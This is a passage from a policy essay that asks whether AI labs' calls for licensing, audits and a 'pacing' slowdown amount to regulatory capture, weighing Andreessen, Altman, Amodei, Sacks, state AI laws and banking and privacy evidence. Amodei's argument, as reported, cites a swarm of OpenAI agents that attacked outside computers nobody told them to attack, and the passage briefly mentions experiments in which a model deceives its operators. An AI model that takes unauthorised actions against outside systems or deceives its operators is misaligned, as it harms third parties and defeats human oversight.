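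Perault was open about the business reason for his view. Labenz described bills that would cover only the five to fifteen companies building the most powerful models, which their sponsors meant as a compromise. Perault called this "the thing we fear most", because lawmakers who write a law for a handful of companies accept, and may help create, a market with only a handful of companies. In such a market, he said, a16z can't invest in startups and help them grow. Most of the firm's startups would never come under such a law, so his objection makes sense mainly for an investor who hopes to own the next frontier lab and already owns part of some existing ones.

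A fair test of the "harmful use" position would be whether a16z supports a specific law that would bind its own companies. For instance, a ban on networks of fake accounts would restrict a use of AI but not its development, and would put Doublespeed out of business.

### How much a motive proves

Andreessen's defenders can point out that he complained about regulatory capture long before AI was a political issue. In December 2014, Utah was trying to ban Zenefits, a startup that gave small businesses free personnel software and earned commissions by selling them insurance. In *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, Andreessen (2014) called the attempt a "classic example of regulatory capture". But a16z had invested in Zenefits earlier that year, so his view suited his firm then, as it does now. Only a case in which he fought regulatory capture at his own firm's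 expense would show that he holds the view on principle rather than out of self-interest.

Self-interest damages testimony, the part of a case that an audience accepts on the speaker's word. A statement is good evidence when the speaker would probably not have made it if it were false. Suppose Andreessen would praise AI with 95 percent probability if it were going to turn out well, and with 90 percent probability if it were not. Hearing him praise it should then raise a listener's confidence that it will turn out well only from 50 to about 51 percent. These figures are invented, but his remarks to Stratechery about what an investor can safely say suggest that the gap between the real probabilities is small.

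The charge of self-interest affects some parts of Andreessen's plan more than others. His forecasts of abundance, and his assurance that an engineer can see there is nothing to fear, rest partly on his credibility as someone close to the work, so his interests are a reason to discount them heavily. His warning about regulatory capture depends much less on trusting him, because anyone can look up how American regulators treated new airlines, or read an AI bill and work out who could afford to comply with it.

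The people Andreessen accuses deserve the same treatment. If a safety researcher's grant depends on public concern, the researcher's opinion is weak evidence of how worried the public should be, but an experiment in which a model deceives its operators should be judged by its method, whoever funded it. When the head of an AI company asks for a licensing law, the request alone is weak evidence about the danger, though the law could still be a good one. Andreessen did not always meet this standard. He linked the phrase about people "paid to attack AI" to a Stanford project, but Jacobs followed the link and found researchers reporting many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

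Andreessen also suggested that AI developers who warn about their own products, seemingly against their interest, are boasting, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer was when he confessed guilt over the atomic bomb. Some of them may be, but a reader who dismisses people who profit from alarm as mercenary and people who lose by it as vain has no way to learn that an alarm is true. The charge of reverse regulatory capture can lead to a similar mistake, because anyone who treats every complaint about capture as an investor's trick will miss the cases in which a company really has written the rules for its rivals.

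## Whether AI companies have sought rules that shut out rivals

Since 2023, some leading AI labs have asked governments to require licences or to give officials the power to stop a release, which fits Andreessen's account. But when legislators wrote bills, the larger companies usually tried to weaken or block them, which is regulatory capture only in the broad sense.

### Requests from 2023 to 2025

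Altman's licensing proposal of May 2023 is the best early evidence for Andreessen's view. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. A newcomer would need the agency's permission to compete with OpenAI, which is the kind of barrier Stigler thought industries would seek.

Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open source projects. A week later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two OpenAI co-founders proposed exempting models below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. A startup building a small model for hospitals would be exempt, but one trying to overtake OpenAI would need a licence once its models became good enough to compete.

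OpenAI lobbied for less regulation in Europe. Documents that TIME published in June 2023 show that it urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that carries heavy obligations. Experts told Wei and colleagues about other attempts to weaken the law by widening its open source exemption and raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. Cédric O, a former French official, also lobbied for an exemption for the French startup Mistral.

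California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. a16z campaigned against the bill, which put it on the same side as three of the largest developers. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

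Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement with the heads of Microsoft that November, which TechCrunch described as a plea against AI regulation. The four men wrote that governments should regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and should aim at the misuse of AI. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest backer and one of the richest companies in the world, so its position suggests that incumbents don't always want barriers. Rules cost incumbents money too, and a barrier benefits them only if the rivals it keeps out would have cost them more.

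By May 2025 Altman had turned against his own idea. He told senators that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had watched the early lobbying closely, including congressional staff, academics and think tank experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

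The sample is small and leaves out the people who know best what the companies want. The interviews are also dated. One interviewee said developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet managed to sell their products successfully, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive, which is less dated. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then has nothing new to pay for while its competitors have to catch up.

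### The 2026 proposals and the charge of a cartel

Anthropic best fits this description. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing that every model above a threshold of computing power be required to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and asked for safeguards against political favouritism. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic.

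Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its lead. In August, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, repeated his claim that Amodei was using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He compared the proposed regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which is known for long queues, and said that models would wait for approval while China went ahead.

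Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed to the exemptions for smaller developers in the California bills, and said that Anthropic had objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low and had wanted stricter tests for the best models than for less capable ones. He argued that AI concentrates power anyway because of the cost of computing, and that well-made rules can restrain the companies that hold that power.

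This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small startups, but a weaker one for companies just below the frontier. Such a company has an advantage only until it catches up. After that, it has to pass the same tests as Anthropic with less money and less experience with regulators. Perault's objection to laws that cover only a handful of companies is mainly about such companies.

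The dispute changed in September, when Amodei asked for a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for acting because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack.

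Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between labs was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Within a day, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs another frontier lab, wrote, "Dario is right."

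Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also doubted the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Both remarks appear in Erick Erickson's column for The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Erickson added that audits cost a startup proportionally more than a large company, while legal liability grows with what a product does. He disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written most of the column. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also preferred product liability to an approval system.

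Four consumers soon took the cartel charge to court. Their complaint against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI uses the companies' public statements to allege an agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The *Noerr* decision protects joint lobbying, but not a private agreement to hold back products. The lawsuit therefore depends on whether the labs did more than ask for permission, and public statements of support don't prove that they did.

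Andreessen's phrase "government-protect[ed] cartel" combines two different things, a cartel and regulatory capture in the narrow sense. A cartel restricts its own members. If the four leading labs agreed to improve their models more slowly, their customers would lose, but a startup outside the agreement would find it easier to catch up. Cartels therefore tend to fail unless something keeps newcomers out, so it matters a great deal whether a slowdown would also bind companies that had not joined.

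Amodei has given differing accounts of how a slowdown would affect the frontier labs' business. In August he said that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models without constraining companies further behind, which would hurt the frontier labs' business. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These statements can both be true if he meant that no leading lab would lose ground to another. But a leader that slows down while its challengers do not will lose ground to them, and will then be tempted to ask for limits on them too.

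By November, Amodei was asking for legal limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, says regulators could stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, not just from selling it. A speed limit on self-improving AI would let a newcomer catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, and a startup with a better method wins a market by overtaking. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

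Some of the harshest reactions came from people who want tighter control of AI companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller expressed a milder form of this doubt in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law gives the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. If he is right, the labs could start much of that work without one.

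In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf and Andreessen both distrust rules that AI companies design for themselves, but Karpf wants a regulator that can impose real penalties, while Andreessen wants no regulator.

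### What the rules would cost a newcomer

Whatever the labs intended, a rule shuts out rivals only if complying costs them a lot. The laws that legislators have passed or nearly passed cover very few companies.

| Law | Developers covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Those that spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or over $10 million adapting one on a large scale | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
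| SB 53 (California) | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Newsom signed it in 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As first passed, those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models; as amended, those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in 2025 |

Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million if chips rent for $2 an hour, because a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours. A startup that has raised $20 million is far below all of these thresholds.

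SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have fully covered a startup that spent $150 million training a model just over the compute threshold and had $40 million in revenue. SB 53 gives such a startup only lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about the model and reporting serious safety incidents. Amodei therefore overstated slightly when he wrote that SB 53 exempts smaller companies "completely".

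Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had several AI models estimate the work of complying with the RAISE Act before its amendment. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, compliance would cost between $200,000 and $600,000, which is at most 0.4 percent of a startup's $150 million training run and 0.06 percent of a larger company's billion-dollar run. The startup bears a proportionally heavier burden, as Andreessen would expect, but an investor who will risk $150 million on a model is unlikely to be put off by another $600,000. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

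Estimates by language models are rough. Besides imposing paperwork costs, SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits and required outside audits. A threshold measured in operations also reaches poorer companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the $140 million run would cost $35 million four years later. A revenue test avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the later laws to SB 1047.

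Requiring approval before release is a much bigger burden than requiring disclosure. If the same startup spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, a three-month wait costs it $30 million, at least fifty times its paperwork bill. Anthropic can sell its existing models while it waits for approval of a new one, but the startup may have nothing else to sell. Sacks's complaint about queues is therefore stronger than his complaint about compliance. It applies more to Amodei's June plan than to the state laws, because the plan's list of proposals set the threshold by computing power and did not exempt companies with little revenue.

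American aviation shows that requiring approval need not keep new companies out of a market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example, decided whether the country needed another airline, while the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's example, decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. In 1978 Congress took away the board's control over entry but kept the safety rules, and new airlines soon began flying. A safety agency can still be slow or biased, but it does not have to consider whether a new company would hurt existing ones.

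Kahn compares AI regulation to restaurant regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, and he thinks the public is better off with those rules even though large chains find them easier to follow. His example shows that safety regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which entry costs hundreds of millions of dollars and there are already few leading companies.

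### Evidence from banking and privacy law

Andreessen cited the big banks' growth after the Dodd-Frank Act as evidence of regulatory capture, but much of their growth came before it. In 2008, two years before Congress passed the law, JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia.

Lux and Greene (2015), in *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, found that community banks' share of American banking assets fell about twice as fast after the Dodd-Frank Act passed in mid-2010 as in the four years before. They blamed the burden of regulation, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the law or the weak economy caused the faster decline.

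In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2016) tried to separate the effects of regulation from those of economic conditions. Their study is closer to Andreessen's concern because it deals with new banks entering the market. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year from 1990 to 2008, but only seven opened from 2009 to 2013. Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least three quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking unprofitable for newcomers. That leaves at most a quarter for regulation, a much smaller effect than Andreessen describes.

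Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, where Dodd-Frank's stricter rules began, held back their growth. An exemption for small companies can protect them but also discourage them from growing. An AI company approaching $500 million in revenue has little reason to stop growing just to avoid a safety report, but it might stop if passing that threshold meant waiting for a licence.

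The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives Andreessen better support. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

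GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones, so it is a better guide to an AI law without thresholds than to SB 53. But the small suppliers lost business because of their customers' choices, and a threshold might not prevent that. If a government certified the largest AI models as safe, a hospital or a bank might refuse to buy any model without a certificate, including models the law exempted.
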